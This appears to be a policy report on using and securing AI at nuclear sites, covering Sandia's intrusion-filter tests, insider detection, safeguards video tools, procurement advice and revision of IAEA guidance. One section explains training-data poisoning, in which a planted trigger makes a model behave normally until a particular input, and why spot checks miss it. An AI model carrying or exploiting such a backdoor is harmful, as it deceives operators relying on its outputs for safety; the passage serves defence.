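The most detailed public figures come from Sandia's tests. In *Security Systems of the Future for SMRs and Microreactors*, Russell (2026) reports a trial outside a perimeter fence in which people walked, ran, crawled on hands and knees, or crawled on their bellies towards the site. Testers made 35 attempts with each type of movement, and the filter detected all 140. By the calculation above, 35 out of 35 means testers can be 95% confident that the detection rate for that movement is at least 92%. Sandia also made 576 intrusion attempts at a mock small reactor, and Russell reports that the filter did better there than the Energy Department requires.

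There is less evidence on nuisance alarms, which Sandia recorded for only 28 hours in the trial outside the fence. If alarms arrive at random, a system that averages one a day has about a 30% chance of producing none in that time. A few days of testing also can't cover a year of snow, fog and migrating birds. In earlier results, Sandia National Laboratories (2023) reported no nuisance alarms from rain and less than one a day from birds.

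Sandia also tested the filter on 95 drone flights. It combined each of three commercial radars with a receiver that picks up radio signals. The receiver alone detected 25% of the flights and had no nuisance alarms.

| | Flights detected, radar alone | Flights detected, combined | Nuisance alarms a day, radar alone | Nuisance alarms a day, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A | 23% | 42% | 60 | 2 |
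| Radar B | 54% | 67% | 509 | 4 |
| Radar C | 80% | 88% | 33 | 2 |

Both results improved in every case because the combination added a second source of information as well as a filter. Russell's summary that detection improved by "10% to 83%" refers to relative gains, such as the rise from 23% to 42%. Even the best combination missed about one drone in eight, so the filter is much closer to meeting the standard for people on foot than for drones.

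The US Defense Department has tested a commercial product, Scylla, which analyses video from existing cameras at an army depot in Kentucky. DefenceTalk's *DoD Tests AI Software, Advances to Improve Physical Security Posture* (2024) quotes the project's leader saying that it detected more than 96% of targets and significantly reduced false alarms. The article does not include the number of false alarms or attempts, so the result cannot be compared with Sandia's.

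Sandia's figures come from people who helped develop the filter. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft guidance on new alarm systems calls for tests by the operator and by a qualified independent body, such as a national laboratory. Sandia is a national laboratory, but it is hardly independent of the filter. In July 2024 the Commission discussed the results with Sandia and asked for an assessment of the filter's vulnerabilities. Sandia planned to have its own security specialists, and then specialists from the Commission and other agencies, try to get past the filter undetected. It aimed to finish in June 2026.

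Russell expects the government to classify any weaknesses the testers find. That is sensible, but buyers without a clearance may learn only that the filter was tested. The assessment also covers only physical intrusion. In September 2025 the software was still in development and not ready to be tested against hackers. The lack of such a test matters because the system would be connected to a site's alarms.

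Russell estimates that, at a small reactor, a perimeter designed around the filter would cost 40% less than a traditional one, partly because it would need no detection lighting or cable trenches. Horowitz points out that such a design would need exemptions from some of the regulator's current rules.

### Why insiders are harder to detect

A perimeter alarm can treat anyone crossing the fence as a threat, but an insider has permission to be on site. On 5 August 2014, someone at the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium deliberately drained the lubricating oil from the turbine of the Doel-4 reactor, and the turbine seized up. The reactor was unharmed but could not restart until the end of the year. Repairs and lost output cost nearly €140 million, according to BRF, Belgium's German-language broadcaster.

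Investigators concluded that the saboteur was an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area, according to The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion*. They never identified the person, nobody claimed responsibility, and the authorities closed the file in 2022.

The laboratory experts use the sabotage at Doel-4 to show the limits of badge records and camera footage, but it is weaker support for AI than it seems because the plant had so little of either. There was no camera near the valve that the saboteur opened. The badge system did not limit people closely enough to the areas their jobs required, so too many people could have opened the valve. The plant began requiring at least two people to be present in its most important areas only after the sabotage.

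Cameras, individual access rights and the two-person rule would probably have done more at Doel than AI. Software can only find patterns in records that someone has kept. With good records, it might have helped investigators afterwards. BRF reports two attempts to sabotage pumps in the preceding weeks, and software could have listed everyone who was nearby on all three occasions.

The Office of International Nuclear Security had already paid for a trial of AI to detect insider threats. *Phase I Closeout Report* (Williams, Abbott and Charlton, 2020) describes how Sandia and the University of Texas at Austin connected commercial neural-network software to the door system of the university's research reactor in November 2019. They reasoned that people at any workplace settle into routines, so software could learn those routines and flag departures from them. Over 90 days they collected 13,653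 door records and 694 records from intrusion sensors.

Even at a teaching laboratory with irregular hours, the routines were clear. The same two people's cards opened the building first on nearly every working day. Arrival times varied widely across the students as a group, but much less for each student.

The tests gave mixed results. The software refused everyone who tried their own card at a door they were not authorized to open, but an ordinary lock system does that too. It was less reliable when a tester used a colleague's card, and it had difficulty identifying whose movement a sensor had detected when several people were in the reactor hall. Williams and colleagues call the results preliminary and do not report a false alarm rate. They propose controlled experiments, such as asking a student to enter the control room late on an agreed night and checking whether the software detects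 it.

Sabotage by insiders is so rare that software has few examples to learn from. It has to learn what is normal instead and flag whatever is not. Most unusual behaviour is innocent, such as coming in at midnight to finish an experiment, so nearly all the flags would be false, as with a filter for nuclear questions.

Williams and colleagues describe two kinds of threshold for raising an alarm. One is a fixed limit, such as five people a day in a sensitive area, and the other depends on the usual pattern, such as a 5% change in the number of visitors. The fixed limit is clearer but produces more false alarms. They compare the task to a medical check-up, in which one high reading means little but several together may justify an investigation.

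More data would help AI tools detect insiders, but collecting it would reduce employees' privacy. Williams and colleagues recommend adding image recognition from cameras and considering *dosimeters* (badges that measure a worker's exposure to radiation) that also report the wearer's position. Some of Baweja and colleagues' experts suggested searching staff emails. An operator that did all this would record the movements and messages of all its employees to catch a saboteur who may never appear. Employees who feel constantly watched could also become less willing to report a colleague's odd behaviour, and such reports help detect insiders. An operator should at least try the two-person rule first, since it doesn't require monitoring private messages.

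### What inspectors already do with AI

Safeguards inspectors have a similar problem with video, because they have to go through the footage that cameras record at a site between visits. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built a tool for Euratom, the EU's nuclear inspectorate, that reduced the events needing close review at an installation from 700 in six months to 11. The tool is now used at installations across the EU, according to the centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026).

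*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that uses a separate model for each camera and area of interest. A large vision model, trained beforehand on other images, turns each picture into a set of numbers. A much smaller program uses these numbers to decide whether something relevant is happening. To train this program, an inspector labels a few images. The tool then selects the images whose labels would improve the program most and copies labels to similar images, so the inspector does not have to label thousands. Several of the paper's co-authors work at the IAEA.

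A security alarm could use the same approach, because fixed cameras at a nuclear site also look at one scene for years. However, the safeguards result doesn't show that AI is ready to guard a fence, because inspectors review old footage and can go back to it if they have doubts, while guards have only minutes to respond. The Joint Research Centre states that the tool still finds every relevant event, but it does not say how many such events the inspectors used to check this.

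The IAEA uses AI in safeguards to review surveillance footage and to find and rank useful public information. According to the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, a report on a workshop in January 2025, AI cannot replace inspectors or recommend conclusions about a state. Rafael Grossi told NDTV that the agency cannot hire 50 more inspectors every time a new reactor starts up, and that its experts will always check what the AI produces.

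The workshop report favours small models built for one task, which are easier to understand than large general ones and sometimes perform better. In *FatCat*, Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) instead used general-purpose models to let a user search surveillance images with written requests. They processed pictures from a training exercise overnight and showed the participants the results on the last day. The participants' approval is encouraging but does not show how many relevant images the search missed.

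### Buying or building

Commercial tools are available now, and their makers can spread the cost over many customers. The case for buying them is strongest in cyber security, because a nuclear operator's office network has much in common with any other company's. They can still be slow to install. At the Texas reactor, installation took longer than expected because the team had to replace door controllers while keeping the alarms working.

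Building a specialised tool can take years. Sandia published a test of its perimeter filter in 2021 and expects to finish turning it into a commercial product in September 2028. By then, general-purpose vision models may do parts of the job better. But Casado-Coscolla and colleagues had to build their own tool partly because no ready-made model recognised the objects that matter in safeguards.

Secrecy can make any purchased tool harder to repair. Management Sciences wrote Sandia's filter, but its employees have no security clearances. If tests reveal a weakness and the government classifies it, Sandia may not be able to tell the programmers what to fix. Russell left the question of what Sandia could tell them to the laboratory's classification office. The problem would be worse with a foreign vendor that sells mainly to shops and warehouses. An operator should therefore find out before buying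 such a product who could repair a classified fault.

The best-documented projects combine the two approaches. Sandia's filter uses commercial radar, lidar and cameras. Sandia evaluates the sensors first, and in 2025 it was preparing to try a commercial lidar at a reactor site, according to Nuclear News' *Sandia and Aeva evaluate intrusion detection system* (2025). The European tool adds a small part that inspectors train to a general vision model. Both developers built only what required nuclear knowledge. This fits the experts' advice to adapt commercial products, and it lets an operator replace the sensors or the vision model when a better one appears.

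### The shared testbed

Baweja and colleagues propose combining the three testing activities at one integrated testbed, where the office and other parts of the Energy Department would evaluate cameras, video software, door systems and other AI products in a standard way. Foreign partners could see how to run such tests. American companies that design new reactors could use the site, and regulators could evaluate AI systems that appear in licence applications. The testers would also look at how adversaries might misuse the products.

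This goes further than some of the experts wanted. One said the office had to do some testing to teach it, "but not in a way that produces a matrix of acceptable or unacceptable things". Yet if two products attempt the same test at the same site, anyone who sees both scores can rank them. The office could avoid an official approved list by giving each vendor and buyer only the scores for the product concerned, but buyers would then have to pay for tests or trust the vendor to compare products. Publishing the scores would be more useful, if the office said which conditions they applied to and retested new versions.

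Some results would have to stay secret. In Sandia's plan, staff in the field label the tests "Test 1", "Test 2" and so on, and note whether the filter detected the intruder. These records are unclassified, and a description of each test may be too, but the two together may be classified because they would show which approach works. Foreign partners could therefore learn the testbed's methods and see overall scores, but probably not the details of the failures. They would need to repeat the tests at home anyway because, as Horowitz notes, soil, sunlight and wind differ even between sections of one perimeter.

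The office doesn't appear to have started the testbed or published any of the proposed test methods. When Baweja and colleagues' paper appeared on its laboratory's website on 30 May 2026, the summary still called it a "potential roadmap". Parts of what they propose already exist. The perimeter at Sandia National Laboratories' *Integrated Security Facility* (2025) has fences, several kinds of outdoor sensor, video and entry control, and Sandia planned a separate test area for its own filter. In Europe, the Joint Research Centre's *Advanced Safeguards Measurement, Monitoring and Modelling Laboratory* lets researchers test new surveillance systems, though for safeguards rather than security. The office would still have to agree on common test methods and open a site to products from different vendors.

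## What should nuclear operators change to protect their sites and the AI they install?

Many operators would be adding AI to computer systems that are already poorly protected. Chatham House, a British policy institute, has described the nuclear industry as "playing catch-up" on cyber security, with old software, missing updates and unsafe working habits, according to NS Energy's *Playing catch-up on cyber safety*. Sellafield, a British nuclear fuel site, pleaded guilty in June 2024 to criminal charges over gaps in its cyber security between 2019 and 2023, a problem inspectors had repeatedly raised. Such an operator has to protect itself against attackers who use AI and decide whether it can safely run AI of its own.

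### Defending a site against attackers who use AI

Lackner and Kara offer five elements as a starting point for regulators, policymakers and operators: data security, a systems approach, stronger cyber security, supply chain checks and readiness for deception. They reject a fixed checklist because AI models change too quickly. They describe each element in a sentence or two and leave the practical steps to each country. The operator of the hypothetical site with the plutonium vault could begin with five changes.

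To improve *data security*, an operator could give staff an approved AI tool that runs on the site's own computers, and forbid them to paste plant documents into public chatbots. Some staff probably paste them in already. Case Lackner and Zarka (2025), in *Nuclear Security and the Nuclear Supply Chain*, cite a McKinsey report on businesses in general. Senior managers estimated that 4% of employees used generative AI for at least 30% of their daily work, but the share was three times as high when employees were asked themselves. Case Lackner and Zarka also suggest that each operator and regulator appoint a "focal point" for managing data.

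A *systems approach* means studying physical security, cyber security and safety together, because one weakness may defeat several protections. If a single power supply feeds the fence sensors, the cameras and the vault alarm, all three can fail at once. Lackner and Kara worry that AI could help attackers find such common causes of failure. An operator could hold a yearly exercise in which guards and computer staff respond together to an attack that starts with a hacker disabling the fence sensors.

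For *cyber security*, Case Lackner and Zarka recommend assuming that an intruder will get in, and arranging systems so that this does not lead to a disaster. AI could also overload the staff who respond. Suppose a site faces 1,000 attempted intrusions a month, and 1% are good enough to take its only specialist a day each. That takes 10 of the specialist's 20 working days. If AI raises the share to 4%, the specialist has 40 days' work every month. The site would then struggle without software that sorts the attempts and handles the simple ones.

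*Supply chain checks* matter because a criminal could pose as a trusted supplier and sell the site a part with a hidden way in for hackers. In 1990 the US General Accounting Office reported that over 60% of operating American nuclear plants had, or were suspected of having, counterfeit or substandard parts. AI makes it easier to forge test data, certificates and pictures of a supplier's staff. The operator could ask the laboratory named on a certificate to confirm it, using contact details that did not come from the supplier.

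Readiness for *deception* means preparing for false messages and attempts to recruit insiders. In 2024 KnowBe4, a computer security training company, held video interviews and checked an applicant's background but still hired a North Korean hacker who had used deepfake technology to create a false identity. Staff at a nuclear site could confirm any unusual request for access or information through a second channel, such as a call to a known number. Lackner and Kara also want staff to be trained about chatbots that attackers might use to befriend and recruit them.

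These changes cost little compared with a new wall, and most would be worth making even if AI helps attackers less than the experts fear. The case for them rests on expert judgement so far, because nobody has compared sites that adopted the five elements with sites that did not. Chatham House sees "only a small possibility" that a cyber operation could cause a meltdown or a large release of radiation, because of reactors' defence in depth. Better cyber security would more often prevent theft of information, damage to equipment and power cuts than a radiation release.

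### Problems that come with installed AI

The five elements do not cover AI inside the plant, which VCDNP had discussed earlier. On 14 and 15 January 2025 it brought together 23 experts in AI, supply chains, cyber security, nuclear operations and nuclear security, in a meeting funded by Canada's foreign ministry. Case Lackner and Zarka drew on the discussions and their own research, so their conclusions are not a record of what all 23 agreed. They conclude that operators can manage but not eliminate the risks in an AI system's supply chain. They call for guidance and national threat assessments that take account of AI, more training, and continued research. They also want security staff to use AI to detect forgeries and trace suppliers.

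One of those risks is tampering with the *training data*, the examples from which a model learns. An attacker could add false examples, or plant a hidden trigger that makes the model behave normally until it receives a particular input. *Balancing Innovation and Nuclear Security for AI and IoT Technologies* (Case Lackner and Zarka, 2026) cites research by Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that a small number of bad examples can influence a language model and that this number barely grows with the size of the training set.

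Spot checks are therefore a weak defence. Suppose a vendor trains a model on a million pictures, of which an attacker has altered 200, and an inspector examines 1,000 at random. The chance that the inspector sees none of the altered pictures is

(1 − 200/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

The inspector would miss the tampering about four times in five. Ordinary performance tests would probably miss it too, since testers are unlikely to try the attacker's trigger by chance. The research was on language models, and camera software may behave differently. An operator can still ask where the training data came from and who could change it, though vendors of commercial models may not know or may refuse to say.

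A model's outputs are also hard to explain, because the model learns its rules from data. Operators have the same difficulty with complicated ordinary software, which they handle by testing the product thoroughly. Case Lackner and Zarka think such testing is a good starting point for AI, but warn that no set of tests can cover every situation. They mention using a second AI system to look for odd behaviour in the first, but point out that the operator would then have to establish that the second is trustworthy.

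Operators depend on a few suppliers, which limits what they can do about a weakness they find. At the end of 2024, the American company Nvidia had between 70% and 90% of the market for AI chips. An operator that builds its own system gains control over the software and perhaps the training data, but it will probably rely on the same chips and start from the same commercial models. It must then decide how much risk to accept, which should depend on what the system does, because a flaw matters more in software that opens doors than in software that drafts reports.

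Responsibility for errors is also often unclear. If an AI system fails to report a failing pump, the vendor may blame the plant's data and the operator may blame the model. Case Lackner and Zarka conclude that people must keep the authority to make decisions and remain accountable for what an AI system does. That protects the public better than letting everyone blame the software, but it doesn't settle how the vendor and the operator should share the cost of an error. This approach also assumes that a person has time to judge the system's output. They warn in their 2026 report that human supervision may not be an adequate control when a decision must be almost immediate.

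### Connected devices

The 2026 report came out of a second workshop, held on 15 and 16 October 2025 with 20 technical experts. It covered the *internet of things*, physical devices that collect data and exchange it over a network, not necessarily the public internet. At a nuclear plant, these could be vibration sensors on pumps or radiation monitors in corridors. AI could compare their readings and find patterns that no single system would reveal. But a plant might go from hundreds of connected devices to thousands or tens of thousands, and each gives hackers another possible way in.

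Case Lackner and Zarka conclude that devices such as wireless sensors are usually harder to add safely to an old plant than to a new design. The world's nuclear power plants were 32 years old on average in 2025, and their designers did not plan for wireless sensors. Some operators would prefer to do without them but may have little choice, because replacement parts often contain networking functions that nobody can turn off and that the manufacturer may not clearly mention. Sometimes the only solution is to remove the component that makes the connection.

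New plants can have old designs too. Engineers began designing the Barakah-4 reactor in the United Arab Emirates in 1992. Construction started in 2015, and the reactor began commercial operation in 2024. A digital system chosen early in such a project may be out of date when the plant opens, and its manufacturer may no longer exist.

Staff and visitors also bring devices into nuclear sites. Phones and smartwatches are the most common problem, but coffee machines, televisions and medical devices may also connect to networks. Case Lackner and Zarka recommend inspecting most incoming electronic items, including kinds that security staff have not worried about before. Some medical devices will have to stay with their users.

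Since operators cannot keep every attacker out, the report mainly recommends putting reliability and resilience ahead of preventing every attack. Reliability here means designing the plant so that digital systems cannot interfere with its basic safety functions. For example, a reactor might cool itself by natural circulation if its computers fail. Resilience means returning quickly to safe and stable operation after an incident.

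This advice suits sabotage better than theft. A reactor can shut down safely during an attack and restart a week later, but restoring a vault's computers doesn't recover stolen plutonium. For theft, the equivalent of reliability would be a barrier that works without software, such as a vault door that two people must open by hand.

### Advice from nine government agencies

The most detailed public advice on installing AI in operational technology is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre wrote it, and nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published it on 3 December 2025.

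The four principles are to understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, set up rules and testing, and keep human oversight and ways to fail safely. CISA counts door access systems as operational technology, so the advice applies to a nuclear site's gates as well as its pumps. The advice is voluntary and addresses all critical infrastructure, including waterworks and power grids, so it leaves out the secret threat assessments and theft of material that make nuclear sites unusual.

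The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, partly because the models can invent facts. Models have become more accurate since then, but the agencies also object that it is hard to trace why a model gave a particular answer, which an operator may need to do to satisfy a regulator.

### One purchase, from contract to retirement

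Suppose the operator of the site with the plutonium vault wants software that monitors the temperature, pressure and vibration of the reactor's cooling pumps and warns staff days before a pump fails. The software might also reveal slow sabotage.

CISA advises operators to check first whether an established tool would do the job. For example, if simple vibration alarms would catch nearly all the failures, the operator should buy those. Otherwise, the operator has to work out whether saving, say, $300,000 a year in repairs justifies the AI's full cost, including $1 million for installation and the cost of security.

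| | Ignoring security costs | At this older reactor | At a new reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Security measures at the start | None | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Yearly saving on repairs | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Yearly security costs | None | $150,000 | $100,000 |
| Years needed to recover the cost | 3.3 | 9.3 | 5.5 |

With security included, the operator of the older reactor needs more than nine years to recover its money ($1,400,000 ÷ $150,000 a year). If the vendor supports the software for only eight years, the purchase loses money, so the operator goes ahead only after the vendor promises ten years of support.

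The operator has the most influence over the vendor before it signs the contract. It uses several of the terms that CISA recommends:

- The vendor supplies a *software bill of materials*, a list of the components in the product, and explains where the AI model came from and where it runs.
- The vendor reports any sign that the AI can give bad advice.
- The vendor may not train other products on the plant's data.
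- The system works on the site's own computers without a constant internet connection.
- The operator can turn the AI features off.

The operator's contract should require the vendor to pay for faults in the model and the operator to pay for faults in the readings it supplies. Specialists in AI and cyber security should help the purchasing staff, as Case Lackner and Zarka recommended in 2025. Without that help, the staff might miss that the vendor's help desk needs a permanent connection to the plant.

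CISA wants operators to test AI software away from the working plant first, then on a more realistic copy with some real equipment. An operator's testers feed the software false readings, as a saboteur might. When they falsify only the temperature of an overheating pump, the software detects that the vibration doesn't match. When they falsify all three of the pump's readings, it reports that the pump is healthy. The operator keeps the software but has a technician check each pump by hand every day with a separate thermometer.

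Once the AI is in use, the plant's network sends copies of the readings to a separate computer that runs it, and nothing can travel back. CISA prefers this arrangement because an intruder in the AI system does not gain a way into the plant. A hacker who took over the software could still hide the signs of a failing pump, but could not shut a pump down. The drawbacks are that the AI cannot adjust a pump and the vendor's technicians must visit the site to install updates.

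In daily use, the operator logs the software's inputs and outputs under an identity separate from any person's. CISA also recommends setting a threshold at which staff go back to a system without AI. In this example, staff replay 20 recorded faults every month, and if the software misses more than two, they return to ordinary alarms until the vendor fixes it. In the third year the operator installs a different make of pump, and the software misses five faults. This is *model drift*, the loss of accuracy when conditions differ from the training data. The daily rounds have kept the technicians in practice, so the plant can run safely while the vendor retrains the model.

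If the vendor goes bankrupt in the ninth year despite its promise, updates will stop and any newly discovered flaw will remain in the software. The staff can use the bill of materials to check whether a flaw affects them. If one does, they can switch off the AI that day, because the ordinary alarms still work. The operator also needs its own plan for retiring the AI, because CISA's stages in the life of an AI system end with operation and maintenance.

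The operator must also destroy its copies of the model and ask the administrators of the bankrupt company to do the same. CISA warns that readings normally useful only briefly may survive inside a model trained on them. Someone who obtained the old model might be able to learn how the reactor behaves.

### What small operators cannot afford

A company with ten reactors can spread the costs of such a purchase, but a university with one research reactor or a hospital with a strong radioactive source usually cannot. Such a site could not pay for a realistic copy of its systems to test on, regular test attacks by experts, or its own AI model. Running a large model on the site's own computers keeps sensitive data on site, but Case Lackner and Zarka note that this typically requires substantial spending on hardware, maintenance and expertise.

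Staffing is a continuing cost. Keeping one person on watch at all times takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, and five or six once they take holidays. AI specialists are also scarce. In a 2024 survey of business leaders that Case Lackner and Zarka cite in their first report, 55% worried about finding enough skilled people within a year, and nuclear sites have to compete with those employers. Case Lackner and Zarka therefore suggest training existing staff where possible.

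The graded approach reduces the burden for sites whose material could do little harm. However, a small organisation can hold dangerous material. Someone could use a hospital's radioactive source to expose people to radiation, and AI materially helped beginners with this kind of attack in Amazon's experiment. Cheap measures matter most at such organisations, such as calling to confirm a suspicious request or leaving a door lock off the network.

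Not installing AI is the cheapest way for an operator to avoid having to secure it. CISA's advice to consider established tools first supports that choice, and a small reactor with ordinary alarms and attentive staff may lose little by going without AI. This would not protect the site from staff who use public chatbots or from networked spare parts. Small operators could also share a specialist or a test system, perhaps at a national laboratory. Some would have no such laboratory, because few countries have the money and people to research these threats and write guidance for operators.

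### The IAEA's research project

The IAEA could fill part of that gap. On 30 April 2025 it approved a research project, described in its *Enhancing Computer Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications for Nuclear Technologies* (2025). Researchers are to identify the weaknesses of AI systems at nuclear facilities and develop ways to protect them. They are also to design training, set up lasting networks of experts and build AI tools that assess a site's security. The IAEA wants facilities and countries to become "informed consumers" of AI, which is a realistic aim for a small operator that will never build its own.

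Research organisations in all IAEA member states could apply to join the project, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. Recruitment seems to have been slow. In 2025 the IAEA listed the project as new and still collecting or evaluating proposals, and Kisii University in Kenya was telling its researchers about it in late October, six months after the approval. The IAEA's project page lists no participants, end date or results.

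The new project may resemble one that the IAEA began in 2016. Participants in the earlier project used a simulated nuclear plant to generate data for training software that detects cyber-attacks, according to the IAEA's *Improving Computer Security Anomaly Detection Techniques through Coordinated Research Projects*. More data of this kind would be useful because plants share few real operating records. Developers therefore often train nuclear AI on artificial data, which may lack the unusual conditions an attacker would create. If the new project produced a public set of simulated attacks on AI systems, a small operator could test a product without building a copy of its own plant.

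The IAEA has also started a project on computer security for small modular reactors, which covers remote operation, cloud computing and AI. Designers of these reactors can still change their plans, so the results could affect how the plants are built. Operators will not have to follow the results of either project unless a national regulator writes them into its rules.

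## Does AI call for new international law or for better guidance?

National regulators take many of their rules from the treaty on physical protection and from the IAEA's guidance. Neither the treaty nor the recommendations in INFCIRC/225 mention AI. Governments could negotiate new law to fill the gap, or keep the existing law and improve the guidance. In April 2025 Nilsson considered both options and favoured better guidance.

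### The case against a new treaty

Nilsson argues that the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material already covers AI. It lists no particular threats and has no specific rules on computer security, so it doesn't need updating whenever attackers find a new tool. Its 2005 Amendment relies on twelve general principles, and Nilsson singles out three. Under principle G, on threat, a state should base protection on its own evaluation of the threat, which today would have to include attackers who use AI. Under principle I, defence in depth, an AI alarm should never be the only protection against the theft of plutonium. Principle J, on quality assurance, implies that a site should have evidence that its AI systems work.

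The other reason is speed. Governments began to strengthen the convention in 1999 and adopted the Amendment in 2005, but it took effect only in 2016. In April 2025, 28 of the convention's parties still had not joined it. An article about AI that took as long would describe technology long out of date.

Treaties can sometimes be quick, however. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted two conventions that September, one on giving early notice of a nuclear accident and one on helping the country affected. Both were in force by the following February. Governments were frightened, and the duties were simple. Neither is true of AI in nuclear security at present, so Nilsson is probably right about the near future, though a serious AI-assisted attack could change that quickly.

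Nilsson would put the effort elsewhere:

- **Guidance:** The IAEA should review its existing publications and add ways to authenticate information and to show that nobody has altered software. It should also cover uses of AI that strengthen security.
- **Peer review:** Experts who visit a country should examine how it manages AI.
- **Industry standards:** Nuclear organisations should work with the bodies that write international standards for AI.
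- **Training:** Courses for nuclear staff should include AI.
- **Cooperation:** Parties to the nuclear, counter-terrorism and maritime conventions should identify the duties these have in common and help one another to meet them.
- **Robots and drones:** Specialists should track whether a machine could get through several checkpoints to a reactor's vital areas, a task that looked overwhelming in 2025.

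### What a general principle requires

Suppose the country with the plutonium vault last assessed the threat in 2021, and the assessment does not mention AI. If officials considered AI this year and decided that it changes nothing, the country has complied with principle G, even if they were wrong. If nobody has reassessed the threat since 2021, the country has probably broken the principle, but the treaty doesn't specify how old an evaluation may be. The principles also apply only as far as is reasonable and practicable, so a government with few experts could argue that assessing AI was not practicable.

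A country that did nothing about AI could also escape attention until an attack exposed it, because the assessment is secret and the IAEA visits only when a state invites it. Parties must send the IAEA the laws and regulations that put the convention into effect, and the agency passes these on to the other parties. In *Nuclear Security* (2024), a resolution of the IAEA's General Conference, member states reminded all parties to do this "without further delay", so some were evidently late. Even a party that sends everything reveals only its laws, not whether its officials have thought about AI.

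A new treaty could impose a clearer duty, such as an assessment of AI threats every two years. This would make it easier to judge whether a country had broken the rule, but violations would be just as hard to detect because the assessments would still be secret. Detecting them would require inspections, which governments show little sign of accepting. The 2024 resolution repeats that responsibility for nuclear security rests entirely with each state. This strengthens Nilsson's case, since a new treaty would take years and would probably leave the main weakness in place.

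### Two gaps in the existing law

The argument that general principles already cover AI fails for radioactive sources, such as those that hospitals use to treat cancer. The convention and its Amendment cover nuclear material and facilities, but not sealed sources that contain no nuclear material. Amazon's experiment found material uplift with such sources.

The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism does cover these sources. It is mainly a criminal law treaty, which sets out what states must make a crime and when they must prosecute or extradite suspects. Under the convention, states are also expected to make every effort to protect the sources, taking the IAEA's recommendations into account. The IAEA also has a non-binding code of conduct on radioactive sources, to which 153 states had made a political commitment by June 2025, according to its *Nuclear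 Security Report 2025* (2025).

The other gap concerns AI companies. The nuclear conventions require states to protect material and punish criminals, but they put no duty on a company whose model helps a thief. UN Security Council Resolution 1373, from 2001, urges states to exchange information faster about terrorists' use of communication technologies. That information could include a warning about a chatbot, but the resolution doesn't require the company that runs the chatbot to do anything. Nilsson's argument is about the nuclear conventions, so it doesn't count against separate international rules for AI developers.

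### How the IAEA is revising INFCIRC/225

If the change has to come through guidance, INFCIRC/225 is the most important document. Case Lackner, in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13*, explains that governments generally treat it as more authoritative than the rest of the Nuclear Security Series, and that some have written it into their regulations. Agreements between countries, and contracts under which the IAEA helps to supply nuclear equipment, also refer to it. Some of these require a country to follow every future revision, so revising the guidance would change that country's obligations without a new treaty.

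Exporters give the guidance more force. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting countries, asks buyers to protect nuclear material and facilities according to the IAEA's recommendations. Nilsson notes that many states have made the group's guidelines a condition for an export licence. A country that wants to buy its first reactor may therefore have little choice but to follow guidance that is formally voluntary.

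But other agreements name one particular revision, so a new text would not change them. And many regulators, especially in countries with advanced nuclear industries, say they follow the spirit of the document rather than every word.

The first version dates from 1972, and the current one, Revision 5, from 2011. The revision process runs as follows:

1. In 2019 the IAEA began to ask member states whether the four publications at the top of its series needed revising. These are the Fundamentals and three sets of recommendations, including INFCIRC/225.
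2. In 2024 they decided to revise all four together. At the end of that year the Nuclear Security Guidance Committee, which is open to every member state, approved the project proposals.
3. Experts started drafting in 2025. Those working on INFCIRC/225 met in Vienna in April and May, and WNTI (2025) reports a third round of meetings on the top publications from 25 to 29 August. The IAEA planned a larger technical meeting for October.
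4. When the draft is ready, the committee decides whether to send it to all member states for comment.
5. The drafters deal with the comments, and the committee decides whether to approve the text for publication.

By June 2025 the revision had reached Step 5 of the IAEA's process, the drafting stage, according to WNTI. The committee tentatively scheduled meetings for June and November 2026, but the IAEA does not appear to have announced that the draft has gone out for comment. The revised Fundamentals are due in 2029. Since one purpose of the project is to make the four texts agree, the revised INFCIRC/225 is unlikely to appear much before then, which would be ten years after the review began.

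The approved changes are modest and include computer security, insiders, emerging threats, and new technologies that could strengthen protection. In its 2024 resolution, the General Conference described the aim even more narrowly, as consistent terminology. Case Lackner favours a limited revision because every member state has to agree and a short list of changes can pass sooner. Recent experience supports this caution. The IAEA's 2024 ministerial conference on nuclear security ended without an agreed declaration, so its two presidents issued a statement on their own responsibility.

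Industry also takes part in the discussions. Peter Bryant, who heads the nuclear transport association WNTI, attended the August meeting as an international expert and chairs the revision of the recommendations on radioactive material, according to WNTI. WNTI's members know the practical difficulties better than most officials, but they would also have to pay for stricter rules.

### The wording that NTI proposed

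NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) offers governments sentences they could put straight into the new text. It builds on Case Lackner's paper and goes further. These are the proposals that matter most for AI:

| Subject | Proposed change | What it could mean at the site with the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Threat analysis (paragraph 3.2) | The state analyses threats continuously, warns operators promptly and monitors how they respond | The operator hears within weeks that a new model can work out guards' response times |
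| Design basis threat (3.2 and 3.39) | It includes tactics that attackers have used in the country or region, and reviews give particular attention to new technologies | Officials consider attackers who use AI to plan a raid or write malicious code |
| Attacks from a distance (3.40) | The paragraph, which now focuses on airborne and other stand-off attacks, also covers new technologies, "digital and otherwise" | The operator prepares for a hacker who never comes near the fence |
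| National rules (3.10) | They cover computer systems, networks and data, with stricter rules where more is at stake | The regulator can ask how the operator protects the AI that watches its cameras |
| New facilities (3.28) | Designers consider cyber security from the start, including every networked device | A new building has no sensor that needs an outside connection |
| Digital systems in use (4.10 and 5.19) | Sites protect them against hacking, manipulation and falsification | The duty covers the maintenance software as well as the alarms |

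The first proposal would probably change the most. Under the present text, a state reviews its system "regularly", so a warning about a new AI model could wait for the next review. By then, anyone might be able to download an equally capable model. NTI would also have the state check what operators did with a warning, which goes beyond Case Lackner's wording.

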